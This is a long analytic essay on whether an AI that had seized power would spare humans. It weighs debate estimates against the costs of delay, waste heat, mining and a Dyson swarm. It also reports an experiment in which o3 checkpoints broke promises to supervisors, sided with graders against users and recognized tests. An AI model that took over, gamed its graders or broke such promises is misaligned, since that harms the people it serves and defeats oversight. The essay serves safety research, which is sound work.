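The arguments about the Sun, Arnault and trade apply only to an AI that is indifferent to people, which an AI that edits people to suit its taste is not. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares describes the post as being about an AI that is "utterly indifferent to us". He agrees that it does not show that AI will probably kill everyone. He would also have to show that the AI is unlikely to care about people at all, which he does not try to do there.

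Soares believes the second claim. He thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that would last as it became more capable, is almost as hard as solving all of alignment. Christiano replied that sparing people would take so little that even a tiny preference could be enough. Soares then allowed that an AI might quite possibly care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he expected it to replace people with a version it liked better, which he does not count as survival.

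## The view that sparing Earth is cheap enough for slight concern to suffice

Soares had explained why an indifferent AI would gain something by killing people. In a 2023 reply under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guessed that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. With so little to gain, even a very faint preference for people to live or die would decide whether the AI killed them.

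Christiano therefore thinks the argument should be about what an AI would care about. He accepts that an AI might be completely indifferent to humans and kill everyone for their resources, but he thinks other causes of death, such as a war between AIs, are more likely. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

### What the AI would gain by killing everyone

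Christiano considers the same reasons for killing people that Soares gives. Burning the biosphere would speed the AI up slightly, which he calls a rounding error. People might fight back, but he estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant points out that the AI could post several superintelligent guards for every person using little energy compared with what people's own bodies need.

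Damage to the environment matters more, because keeping the Earth livable means building industry more slowly. Christiano guesses that this would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He thinks the delay would be hours or days if the AI's abilities grew as suddenly as Soares and Yudkowsky expect. He did not calculate these figures from a limit on how much heat the Earth can take.

He then compares the AI with people, arguing that most societies would spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources (about $100 a year) on protecting the environment, respecting gods that most of their members doubt, or treating fictional characters well. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov similarly expects that if AIs endorse human welfare even slightly, they would probably leave people alive and comfortable but permanently without power.

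### Why delay is the main expense

The energy that people use would hardly matter to an AI that could expand across the reachable universe. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, counts about 20 billion galaxies that a signal sent from Earth today could ever reach, containing at least 10²¹ stars. The sunlight that falls on Earth is half a billionth of the Sun's output, and less than 10⁻³⁰ of the output of all those stars.

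Delay is much more expensive because it affects everything at once. If the first probes leave a month late, they arrive everywhere a month late, and by then the expansion of the universe has carried some galaxies out of reach. Ord puts the present limit at 16.5 billion light years and calculates that it shrinks by about one light year each year. The volume inside the limit depends on the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is

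3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about 3 galaxies a year. Slower probes could reach fewer galaxies, but each year of delay would put nearly the same proportion of them out of reach at any speed above 2% of the speed of light. Readers can therefore check the estimates in the debate about reserves without knowing how fast an AI's probes would travel.

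| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Whose estimate it matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 10⁻¹² | The low end of Christiano's range |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Christiano's guess for a livable Earth |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Greenblatt's probable limit for sparing the Earth |
| 3 years | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Greenblatt's outer limit for sparing the Earth |
| 5½ years | 10⁻⁹ | The high end of Christiano's range |

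The estimate of a billionth is sound, since sparing the Earth would have to delay the AI by more than five years before it lost that much. This assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that the limits may not apply if that model is wrong. He also points out that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it raised a civilization's chance of success by one part in 5 billion. A patient AI might want to spend some time checking its probes, in which case part of the delay would happen even if it didn't spare the Earth.

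### Uploads, shelters, the Earth and the solar system

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt ranks ways of keeping people alive by the share of the AI's resources they would take. Uploading people would take the least, and might take a trillionth or less. Keeping them physically alive in shelters would take more, and preserving the Earth would take the most, though he thinks even that would probably take less than a billionth.

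Greenblatt explains in the discussion that each option would set the AI back mainly by delaying it. To upload people, the AI would have to round them up and scan them before its industry kills them. To shelter people, it would have to round them up, build the shelters and keep them supplied. He suggests the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, slow down while it moved everyone in, and then carry on. This would probably take less than a month. To spare the Earth, the AI would have to do more of its growing in space, which he expects to delay it by less than three years and probably less than one.

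So an AI's concern could be strong enough to save everyone's life but too weak to save the planet. Suppose an AI would give up a ten-billionth of its resources for people. At Ord's rate, it could accept a delay of about six and a half months, which is plenty of time to build shelters but too short to spare the Earth if that takes a year.

In the long run, the AI would give up almost nothing more by leaving people the whole solar system instead of only Earth. Greenblatt estimates that giving humans an entire star, a few decades after the takeover, would take much less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources. This is consistent with Ord's star counts, which put one star at 10⁻²¹ of the total at most. By comparison, delaying expansion by a month loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or 25 billion stars if the galaxy has 100 billion.

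At the start, however, the Sun is the only star the AI has. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that launching probes to the entire reachable universe would be relatively simple for a star-spanning civilization, but an AI that has just taken over the Earth is not one yet. If it left the Sun and the other planets alone from the beginning, it would have to send a small probe to another star and build its industry there. The nearest is 4.2 light years away, so a probe at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to arrive. With another eight years for building, the whole expansion would start 50 years late, and the AI would lose about nine billionths of the galaxies. That is still very little, but it is 50 times the loss from a one-year delay.

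The AI could avoid most of this loss by using the solar system for a few decades and then giving humans the Sun and whatever remained of the other planets.

### Greenblatt's probabilities

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and all his probabilities assume that a misaligned takeover has already happened. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AI is impatient, say, or is racing other AIs. Together these give

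0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68,

or about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

Two adjustments raise this figure slightly. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive, enough to devote more than a thousandth of its resources, which would overcome most of the obstacles. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. Greenblatt's final estimate is about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

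He adds about 4% for an AI that actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and about 5% for the struggle over power, which brings the total chance of extinction to roughly 25%. If humanity survives, he still expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll is about half of everyone now alive.

The other 75% includes outcomes where people survive in shelters or as consenting uploads, as well as those where the Earth is preserved. Greenblatt gives no separate probability for preserving the Earth, but it must be lower than 75%, because he ranks this as more demanding for the AI than the alternatives.

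The result depends heavily on the 85%. A commenter on the notes on the website of Redwood Research, the AI safety organization where Greenblatt works, shared many of his intuitions but put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Replacing the 85% with that figure lowers the chance that a small motive saves people to around 10%.

### Where slight concern could come from

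Training might leave an AI with some concern for people. Christiano argues that preferences form messily and that most minds probably lack simple, coherent ones. He sees many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilization that created it. Humans are the main example of a mind with such scattered sympathies, and a critic in the later discussion of Greenblatt's notes objected that the argument generalizes from one case.

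The AI might also meet aliens who wanted humans alive and would give it something in return for sparing them. Some writers think the AI could even make such a trade with beings it never meets, if each side can predict what the other would do and acts accordingly. They call this acausal trade. *why asi might preserve its progenitors* similarly argues that a misaligned AI could have selfish reasons to preserve humanity if it thought that aliens, their AIs, or the operators of a simulation might one day observe it.

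Greenblatt relies on payment slightly more than on the AI's own values. In a later comment he gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough by themselves to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided that the AIs cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

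1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 0.84,

which is close to his original 85%. But he agrees that they are correlated, and the conditions on trade might not hold, so the real figure should be lower. He had in fact become a bit less optimistic, and now thought there was about a 35% chance that rapid industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity or do something similarly bad to them.

Buyers might also pay the AI to preserve something other than living people. A commenter suggested that a stored copy of humanity would appeal to more buyers, including merely curious ones, and that the AI could rebuild a solar system later for a customer who wanted one. Greenblatt replied that it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something almost as bad for humans as death.

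### A share of resources or a fixed amount

The strongest objection in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes is that a slight preference may have no effect on what an AI does. The commenter who raised it imagines valuing peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. Someone with those tastes would spend the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. In the same way, an AI might always choose more galaxies over having humans around, and even a billionth of 20 billion galaxies is 20 galaxies.

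In an example from the Redwood reader, an AI counts each human it kills as −1 and each star it can use as +1,000. The lives of 8 billion people are then worth 8 million stars, and according to the reader, such an AI would slow its expansion a little to spare them. But delay loses three galaxies a year. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, that is 8 million stars in about 14 minutes, so this AI would let everyone die if saving them delayed its expansion by half an hour.

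Greenblatt replied that slight concern in his sense is a share of resources, which the AI would still give up after learning that it was extremely rich. Let R be the AI's total resources and c the share it loses by sparing people. If its concern is a fixed amount K, its score might be

R + K, with K counted only if people live,

and it spares them when K is greater than cR. If it instead values resources in proportion to what it already has, its score might be

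ln R + k, with k counted only if people live,

and it spares them when k is greater than −ln(1 − c), which is almost exactly c. For a month's delay, c is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The first AI must value people at more than about 25 billion stars, and the figure rises if the universe holds more stars. The second needs only a k greater than 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, however large the universe is.

A logarithm like this means that each extra galaxy matters less than the one before. Greenblatt says his view does not require such diminishing returns, because an AI might be reluctant to harm beings that already exist, as people are. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter ended up arranged would not spare anyone.

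His critics consider that second sort of AI much more likely. One argued that Greenblatt was attributing to a superintelligence the human habit of ignoring scale, and that a mind with this habit in general would be worse at many other things. Another allowed eight tonnes of matter for each person and estimated that a computer of that mass could do in one second what all of today's computers would do in 3 billion years. Eight tonnes each for 8 billion people is 6.4 × 10¹³ kilograms, though, which is about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass, so an AI that thought in proportions would hardly notice it.

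Developers might be able to influence which kind of AI they get. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing value, so that they would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. This is meant to make a misaligned AI prefer a modest payment to a risky rebellion. If it rebelled anyway and won, the same preference would make it care less about the galaxies it lost through delay. It would still need some concern for people, because if k is zero it gains nothing by sparing them.

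Greenblatt's idea of slight concern is coherent, and people sometimes behave that way. But the objection weakens the step from "the AI would probably care a little" to "the AI would probably give up a billionth of its resources", since many forms of slight concern would not outweigh 20 galaxies.

### Impatience, races and neglect

Sparing Earth sacrifices little only if the AI values the distant future almost as much as the present. Greenblatt says slight concern could fail if the AI thought a month's delay would lose much more than a millionth of what it wanted. Discounting the future at just 0.0012% a year is enough to make the loss a millionth. At 3% a year, an ordinary rate for a human investor, a month's delay loses about one part in 400. That is more than 100 million times the loss from galaxies passing out of reach, and even an AI willing to give up a thousandth of its resources to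 spare Earth would not accept it.

Greenblatt answers that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they would gain less from a takeover that took years to benefit them and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans. This helps, but an impatient AI could still find a quick takeover worthwhile.

Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Expanding a few days faster barely changes the total resources the AIs can obtain, but it can greatly change how they divide them. If two AIs of equal size double their industry every year and one pauses for a month, it ends up about 6% smaller than its rival. If they double every month, it ends up half its rival's size. An AI that cared slightly about people would give up 10⁻¹¹ of the universe for them much more readily than half of its power during a war.

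Soares replied that he does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the winner could spare people with the least loss to itself, though he doubts that it would want to. Greenblatt thinks a race would be fatal only if the AIs could not coordinate. If they all agreed to pause for the same month, none would fall behind and the loss to each would again be tiny. This would work only if each AI could check that the others had paused.

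An AI might also care a little but never act on it. Greenblatt notes that human organizations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, though he thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might do better. A commenter described a version of this problem in which an AI chooses partly at random, in proportion to how much it likes each option. Such an AI might occasionally save the Earth if that took one decision. But if it took three decisions in a row, and the AI had a 1% chance of making each one, it would succeed one time in a million.

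### Odd preferences about the Earth

If very small motives can determine what happens to the Earth, strange ones can too. The commenter who mentioned peaches listed some that an AI might pick up from its training. It might want to make the Earth beautiful, fill it with intelligent life, maximize obedience to the law, or create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Christiano himself suggests that an AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. None of these would take a larger share of the universe than preserving the Earth would, and several would leave no room for people.

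Greenblatt's estimates include the possibility that an AI has preferences that are harmful to people. He puts the chance that such preferences lead to mass death at about 8%, and to extinction at about 4%. He thinks an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on something less specific than wanting currently living people to be in a particular state.

Even an AI that wanted living things to do well might not choose to protect people in particular. Another commenter noted that an AI that cared as much about whales and chimpanzees as about humans would find it far more complicated to look after everyone. A further suggestion was that the AI could satisfy a wish for human company with an imitation that needs few resources, as a child might be content with a plush toy instead of a pet. People therefore need the AI to want them as they are, rather than a substitute, as well as to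 be willing to set aside resources.

### What experiments show about an AI's motives

Researchers can study how training changes the goals of present models, though they cannot test an AI that has taken over the world. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a simulation in which a simple program learned to choose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on the quality of the action and not on a separate trait. Training still made the trait more common when it was positively correlated with quality, and less common when the correlation was negative. An AI could therefore pick up some concern for people without being rewarded for it, if considerate behaviour usually went with success in training. It could likewise lose that concern if considerate behaviour interfered with success.

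A larger experiment concerns reward-seeking, in which a model tries to do whatever it believes its grader will reward. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

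The copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool in a programming task that they could finish only by using it. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it expected the grader to reward. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader against users or developers also grew on average as training went on.

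A model's kindness in tests does not prove that it would be kind when no one could reward it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pleases graders only to protect some other goal has no reason to continue once the graders lose their power over it. Their method cannot distinguish such a model from one that wants reward for its own sake. The difference could matter after a takeover, because the first model would turn to its other goal, while the second might concentrate on controlling its own rewards.

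The results do not show that an AI would have no concern for people. A model could seek reward in nearly everything it did and still be willing to give up a billionth of its resources for them. The results also come from a single training run with no safety training, and the tasks were mostly short programming problems. They support Christiano's point that training produces preferences nobody planned, since OpenAI did not intend o3 to care about its grader.

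A motive that small would be very hard to measure. Each of the promise-breaking rates comes from about 300 trials, so it could be wrong by several percentage points. Researchers could instead test whether a model would help someone when doing so meant giving up almost nothing. But Højmark and colleagues found models that recognized such choices as tests and picked the answer they thought the graders wanted, so a model that helped might only be seeking approval.

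## Heat from industry on Earth before the AI moves to space

Christiano worried more about rapid industrialization than about a Dyson swarm. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he said it was "pretty complicated" to work out how much an AI would have to slow down to keep the planet livable. Heat is the easiest part to calculate because it depends almost entirely on how much energy the industry uses.

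### Why industry warms the planet

Whether industry adds heat to the Earth depends on its source of energy. Coal, uranium and fusion fuel hold energy that would otherwise stay stored, so using them adds to the heat from the Sun. Power beamed down from collectors in orbit does the same. Wind turbines add almost nothing, because they run on energy from sunlight that the Earth has already absorbed.

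A solar panel on the ground warms the planet if it is darker than the surface it covers. Suppose desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%. The panel then absorbs an additional 25% of the sunlight, slightly more than the 22% it turns into electricity, so each joule of electricity adds roughly one joule of heat. Panels floating on the sea would add almost no heat because water is already dark, but they would shade everything living below them.

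If P is the power that the Earth takes in and radiates away, R its radius and σ the constant used earlier for radiators, then its effective temperature T satisfies

P = 4πR²σT⁴.

Today P is the 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W of absorbed sunlight and T is 255 K. If industry adds a fraction x of that sunlight as new heat, the effective temperature becomes

T = 255 × (1 + x)^¼.

Temperature rises with the fourth root of power, so doubling the heat raises it by 19%, which is an increase of 48 K from 255 K.

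| New heat from industry (W) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings of present energy use | Rise in effective temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1% | 6.0 | 0.6 K |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 10% | 9.3 | 6 K |
| 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 20% | 10.3 | 12 K |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 100% | 12.6 | 48 K |

Humanity's waste heat is about 0.04 watts per square metre and warms the planet by a hundredth of a degree. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example in which fusion plants produce half as much power as the sunlight falling on the Earth and warm it by tens of degrees. The formula gives 37 degrees.

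The surface would warm by more than these figures, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. New heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight is about 2.4 watts per square metre, roughly 60% of the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which would eventually warm the Earth by around 3 K. So the 0.6 K in the first row would probably end up closer to 2 K. People could live with that, though it would be unpleasant, but not with the warming in the last row.

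### How quickly industry could get there

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, gives one of the most detailed estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow. It uses US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with the machinery each industry needs, to calculate how quickly the whole economy could copy itself if robots and computers did all the work. It assumes no new technology apart from the automation. In the model, a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four workers, so it pays for itself in about six weeks.

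The model allows for poorer ores, a switch from fossil fuels to a renewable grid, and an average delay of six months before new buildings come into use. In it, the economy doubles every 1.2 years if factories run as hard as they could in an emergency, and every nine months if they never stop. Supplying people's consumption would lengthen the doubling time to between 1.2 and 2.2 years. An AI that had taken control would not have to do this, so the shorter doubling times are more relevant here.

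If energy use grows in step with output, the years until industry reaches each level of heat are:

| Doubling time | 1% of absorbed sunlight | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 9 months | 4.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 1 year | 6 | 9 | 12.6 |
| 2.2 years | 13 | 20 | 28 |

The first row is for readers who expect better technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that living things can double in days or weeks, and take this to suggest that industry might eventually grow even faster.

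These years start only once the economy is fully automated and consists mostly of heavy industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that shifting the US economy into that form would itself take several years. One reader of the series thought chips could also hold growth back, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first, because chip factories are complex and slow to build. The reply was that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, though the model could miss a shortage within a larger sector.

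Fuel could also be a constraint. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium hold about 640,000 exajoules of energy. An industry that doubled every year would use less than a tenth of that, about 55,000 exajoules, by the time it reached the 1% level. It would need about 5.5 million exajoules to reach 100%, far more than these fuels hold. An AI could therefore reach 1% with ordinary fuels but would need fusion or sunlight to reach 100%. Fusion fuel would not run out. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, holds more than twenty million times as much energy as all the other fuels combined.

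*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of objections to rapid growth, concludes that physical limits are very unlikely to block such growth this century because the economy is still so far from them. This is compatible with the figures above, since an economy can grow a thousandfold before its heat warms the planet by about ten degrees, and nothing would force it to stop there. The limit that matters for a reserve is how much heat people can tolerate, which is less than machines can.

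### When the planet stops being habitable

In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam calculate how waste heat would change the surface temperature of an Earth-like planet if its inhabitants' energy use grew by 1 to 3% a year. At around 1%, the planet loses its liquid water within about 1,000 years of the start of that growth, whether the energy comes from fuel or starlight.

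Balbi and Lingam's highest threshold is a surface temperature of about 330 K, or 57 °C, but they also consider 6 K and 12 K of warming, at which life already suffers. By the fourth-root rule, raising today's average surface temperature of 14 °C to 57 °C takes new heat equal to about 75% of absorbed sunlight, which present energy use would reach after 12.2 doublings. That would take about 850 years at 1% annual growth and 290 years at 3%, but only 12 years if an AI's industry doubled every year. In that last case, the 6 K and 12 K thresholds would come two or three years earlier.

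In their model, a species has centuries to notice the problem and move its industry into space, which is one of the solutions they discuss. An AI could do the same. It would have far less time, but it would also need much less time to plan.

Nachtrieb and Smith use a more extreme threshold, which they call the Kelvin limit, where waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100 °C. They find that energy use growing 15% a year reaches this limit in 67 years. Their formula starts from the effective temperature of 255 K and so leaves out the greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual surface temperature gives about 62 years, a small difference because energy use doubles about every five years at that rate. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their work, notes that 67 years is an upper bound, since the Earth would be uninhabitable long before its surface reached 100 °C.

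### Machines that eat the biosphere

Most estimates of industrial growth assume factories much like today's. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Robert Freitas, 2000) considers much faster growth, in which microscopic robots turn living matter into copies of themselves. Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calls this ecophagy, the eating of an ecosystem. Nobody has built such robots, but they are a useful extreme case because they would need no mines or power stations.

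Freitas estimates that the simplest such robot would need about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else limited copying, one robot and its descendants could turn the biosphere's roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter into robots and waste in about two hours. Robots spreading on the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the globe, but starting from a million places would cut this to 40 minutes. A shortage of sulphur might slow copying by a factor of up to 41, though better designs could use less of it.

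Heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of robot releases about 100 megajoules, and he calculates how slowly the last doubling would have to go to keep the Earth below a given temperature:

| Warming, in Freitas's model | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 4 K | 20 months |
| 19 K | 4 months |
| To the boiling point of water | 12 days |

Robots that kept to the second row would reach the heat limit after converting only a thousandth of a percent of living matter. Their last 17 doublings would take about seven months. Drexler, who developed much of the theory of such machines, thought that building a kilogram might in principle release a thousandth as much heat. In that case, the last doubling could take about 17 minutes without boiling any water.

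In a reply to Freitas, Peter McCluskey noted that the robots could first kill living things by cutting them into small pieces, then do the chemistry that releases most of the heat later. This seems right, and it means that heat limits how fast the robots could use the biosphere more than how fast they could destroy it.

Freitas wanted to show that defenders would have time to detect the robots by their heat and stop them. After a takeover there would be no such defenders, so his 20-month minimum would apply only to an AI that chose to keep the Earth cool.

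Freitas's figures also suggest that the Earth can cool only a small volume of active machinery. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) had already proposed that the planet's energy balance limits the total mass of active nanorobots. The later paper says useful designs need between 10⁵ and 10⁹ watts per cubic metre. At 10⁷ watts per cubic metre, machines giving off a total of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W would fit in a cube about 500 metres on each side.

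### Boiling the oceans

People who discuss AI takeover sometimes say that an AI would boil the oceans. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page in the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists "boiling the oceans as coolant" among the speculative technologies in the book's closing story and refers readers to Freitas. The idea is that water absorbs a lot of heat as it turns to steam, so an AI whose industry produced more heat than the planet could radiate might use the sea to absorb the excess.

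Freitas puts the mass of the oceans at 1.36 × 10²¹ kilograms. Warming a kilogram of water from about 4 °C to 100 °C takes 0.4 megajoules and turning it to steam takes another 2.26, so the total is

1.36 × 10²¹ × 2.66 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules.

Freitas estimates that burning the biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, enough to warm the sea and the land by a hundredth of a degree if the heat spread evenly. Fusion, however, could release enough energy to boil the oceans using less than 0.03% of the deuterium in them.

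An industry giving off 10¹⁷ W would take about 1,100 years to release enough heat to boil away the oceans. The oceans might not boil even then, because the planet would radiate heat away as it warmed. If surface temperature rises with the fourth root of the power radiated, it would settle somewhere above 60 °C, although the extra water vapour could push it much higher. At 10²⁰ W, boiling the oceans away would take just over a year. A planet near boiling point can radiate only about half a percent of that power, so nearly all the heat would go into the water.

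Boiling the oceans within a year is therefore possible in principle, but energy use would have to double about 22 times from its present level. Warming of 12 K would take only ten doublings. If energy use doubled every year, people would be living in dangerous heat about 12 years before industry could boil the oceans that fast.

The sea would delay some of the warming. Freitas puts its heat capacity at about 6 × 10²⁴ joules per degree, so an industry giving off 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W would need about 160 years to warm all of it by one degree. But the deep ocean takes up heat slowly, so the surface, where people live, would warm faster. If industry doubled every year until it gave off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, it would by then have released 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules. That would warm the whole sea by less than a degree, but if the heat stayed in the top hundred metres, the surface would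 already be something like 20 degrees warmer.

### What a heat limit would take from the AI

An AI that cared slightly about people could limit the new heat from its industry on Earth to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W, which is 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs and about 63 times humanity's present energy use. This limit is only an example, since no physical threshold lies exactly there. It would not apply in space, so how much growth the AI gave up would depend on how quickly it could move its industry there.

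If the AI used a tenth of its allowed power for launches, at the minimum of about 6 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram, it could lift

1.2 × 10¹⁴ W ÷ (6 × 10⁷ J/kg) = 2 × 10⁶ kg per second,

or about 6 × 10¹³ kilograms a year. This is 25 times the weight of iron ore that people now mine each year.

Real launchers waste energy, and making the cargo takes energy too. If each kilogram needed 6 × 10⁸ joules to launch, ten times the minimum, and another 10⁹ joules to manufacture, the AI could still send up about 2.4 × 10¹³ kilograms a year using all the allowed power. The kinetic energy that a spacecraft carries away from Earth also does not warm the planet.

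At the higher launch rate, satellites with the 100 kilowatts per tonne that SpaceX plans would use 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W after about ten weeks, as much power as the heat limit allows on Earth. At the lower rate, reaching that level would take about six months. Once the AI's industry in space was growing by itself, the heat limit on Earth would barely affect it.

This supports Christiano's guess of a delay closer to a month than a year, but only if the launchers already exist. Rockets now lift a few thousand tonnes a year. The AI would have to raise that more than ten-million-fold while the rest of its industry grew 63-fold. It could start building launchers early, since it would eventually need them whether or not it spared anyone. But an AI that ignored people could delay the launchers and keep building factories on the ground.

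The delay could be much longer if industry grew more slowly in space. If an AI that didn't care about people could stay on Earth and double its industry every year, it would grow a hundredfold beyond the limit in 6.6 years. If an AI that spared people launched only a small starting stock and its machines in space doubled every two years, the same growth would take 13 years. The extra 6.6 years would raise the loss to slightly over a billionth of the reachable galaxies, more than Christiano or Greenblatt expects. The loss therefore depends much more on how well factories work in space than on the exact temperature people can bear.

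The AI could also offset heat from additional industry by reflecting more sunlight. Freitas mentions that a large enough population of machines could control how much light the Earth reflects, though this would also release some heat. If the Earth absorbed 1% less sunlight, industry could give off another 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W without changing the effective temperature. This works well for small amounts of heat, but offsetting a great deal would leave the planet too dark for many crops, even though the temperature would be comfortable.

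### Exhaust, mining and pollution

A limit on heat does not limit the other damage from industry, some of which would come sooner. If the AI used coal for the 55,000 exajoules it needed to reach the 1% level, it would release about 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly twice what people have emitted since 1850. That would probably warm the Earth by about 2 degrees, as much as the waste heat would, and the gas would keep trapping heat for centuries after the AI had left. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also describes burning coal on that scale as catastrophic for the climate, but an economy run entirely on solar or nuclear electricity would grow more slowly at today's prices.

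Launches could do similar harm. Even if rockets wasted no energy, supplying 1.2 × 10¹⁴ W from natural gas would release about 210 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, around five times humanity's present emissions. An AI that wanted to protect the climate would need to make its rocket fuel from carbon dioxide already in the air or launch with electricity. Either option would take extra equipment and probably extra time.

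Mining would spread over much more land. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that in an economy ten times the size of today's, copper mines would use ore containing about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% now. Each tonne of copper would require digging more than three times as much rock, and the mines would produce ten times as much copper, so they would dig over thirty times as much rock as today. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, and its ores are plentiful, but smelting it takes about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne.

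The economy would reach ten times its present size after a little over three doublings, about half the number needed to reach the 1% heat level. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that rapid industrial growth could bring a surge of mining and environmental destruction that would be hard to reverse. An AI that kept to a safe heat limit could still poison rivers, clear forests and take farmland, so it would need to restrict these as well to keep Earth livable for people.

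## Keeping daylight when collectors surround the Sun

An AI that moved its industry into space would heat the ground less, but its solar collectors could block the Earth's daylight. In the best-known plan for a Dyson swarm, the collectors circle the Sun at Mercury's distance, well inside the Earth's orbit.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out this plan in *Eternity in six hours* to power the launch of probes to other galaxies. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Turning half of Mercury's mass into mirrors would provide 3.9 kilograms for each square metre, equal to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The mirrors would focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells, and some of the power would go back to Mercury to lift more material.

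In this model, dismantling Mercury starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, and a tenth of that is used to throw material off the planet, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram. Turning the material into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

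The swarm itself would take longer to finish, because the last material to leave Mercury still needs five years of processing. On these assumptions, each square metre of collector lifts enough material in a year for about 134 more. If the swarm grows as e^(gt), with t in years, the five-year delay means that

g × e^(5g) = 134, so g ≈ 0.98.

The swarm therefore doubles every eight or nine months. When the last of Mercury left, less than 1% of the collectors would be in place. Without a gap, the Earth would lose nearly all its daylight in the following five years:

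| Time before the swarm is complete | Collectors in place | Earth's sunlight if none overlap | Earth's sunlight if they overlap at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.7% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 years | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 years | 14% | 86% | 87% |
| 1 year | 37% | 63% | 69% |
| 6 months | 61% | 39% | 54% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 37% |

The last column accounts for collectors that pass in front of one another and so leave gaps elsewhere. An AI that wanted all the light would add collectors until the gaps closed.

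Faster growth would give even less warning. The educational video channel Kurzgesagt counts about 60 doublings from a single collector to a full swarm. At one doubling a month, the swarm would take five years to complete, and the Earth would still have 99% of its sunlight seven months before completion.

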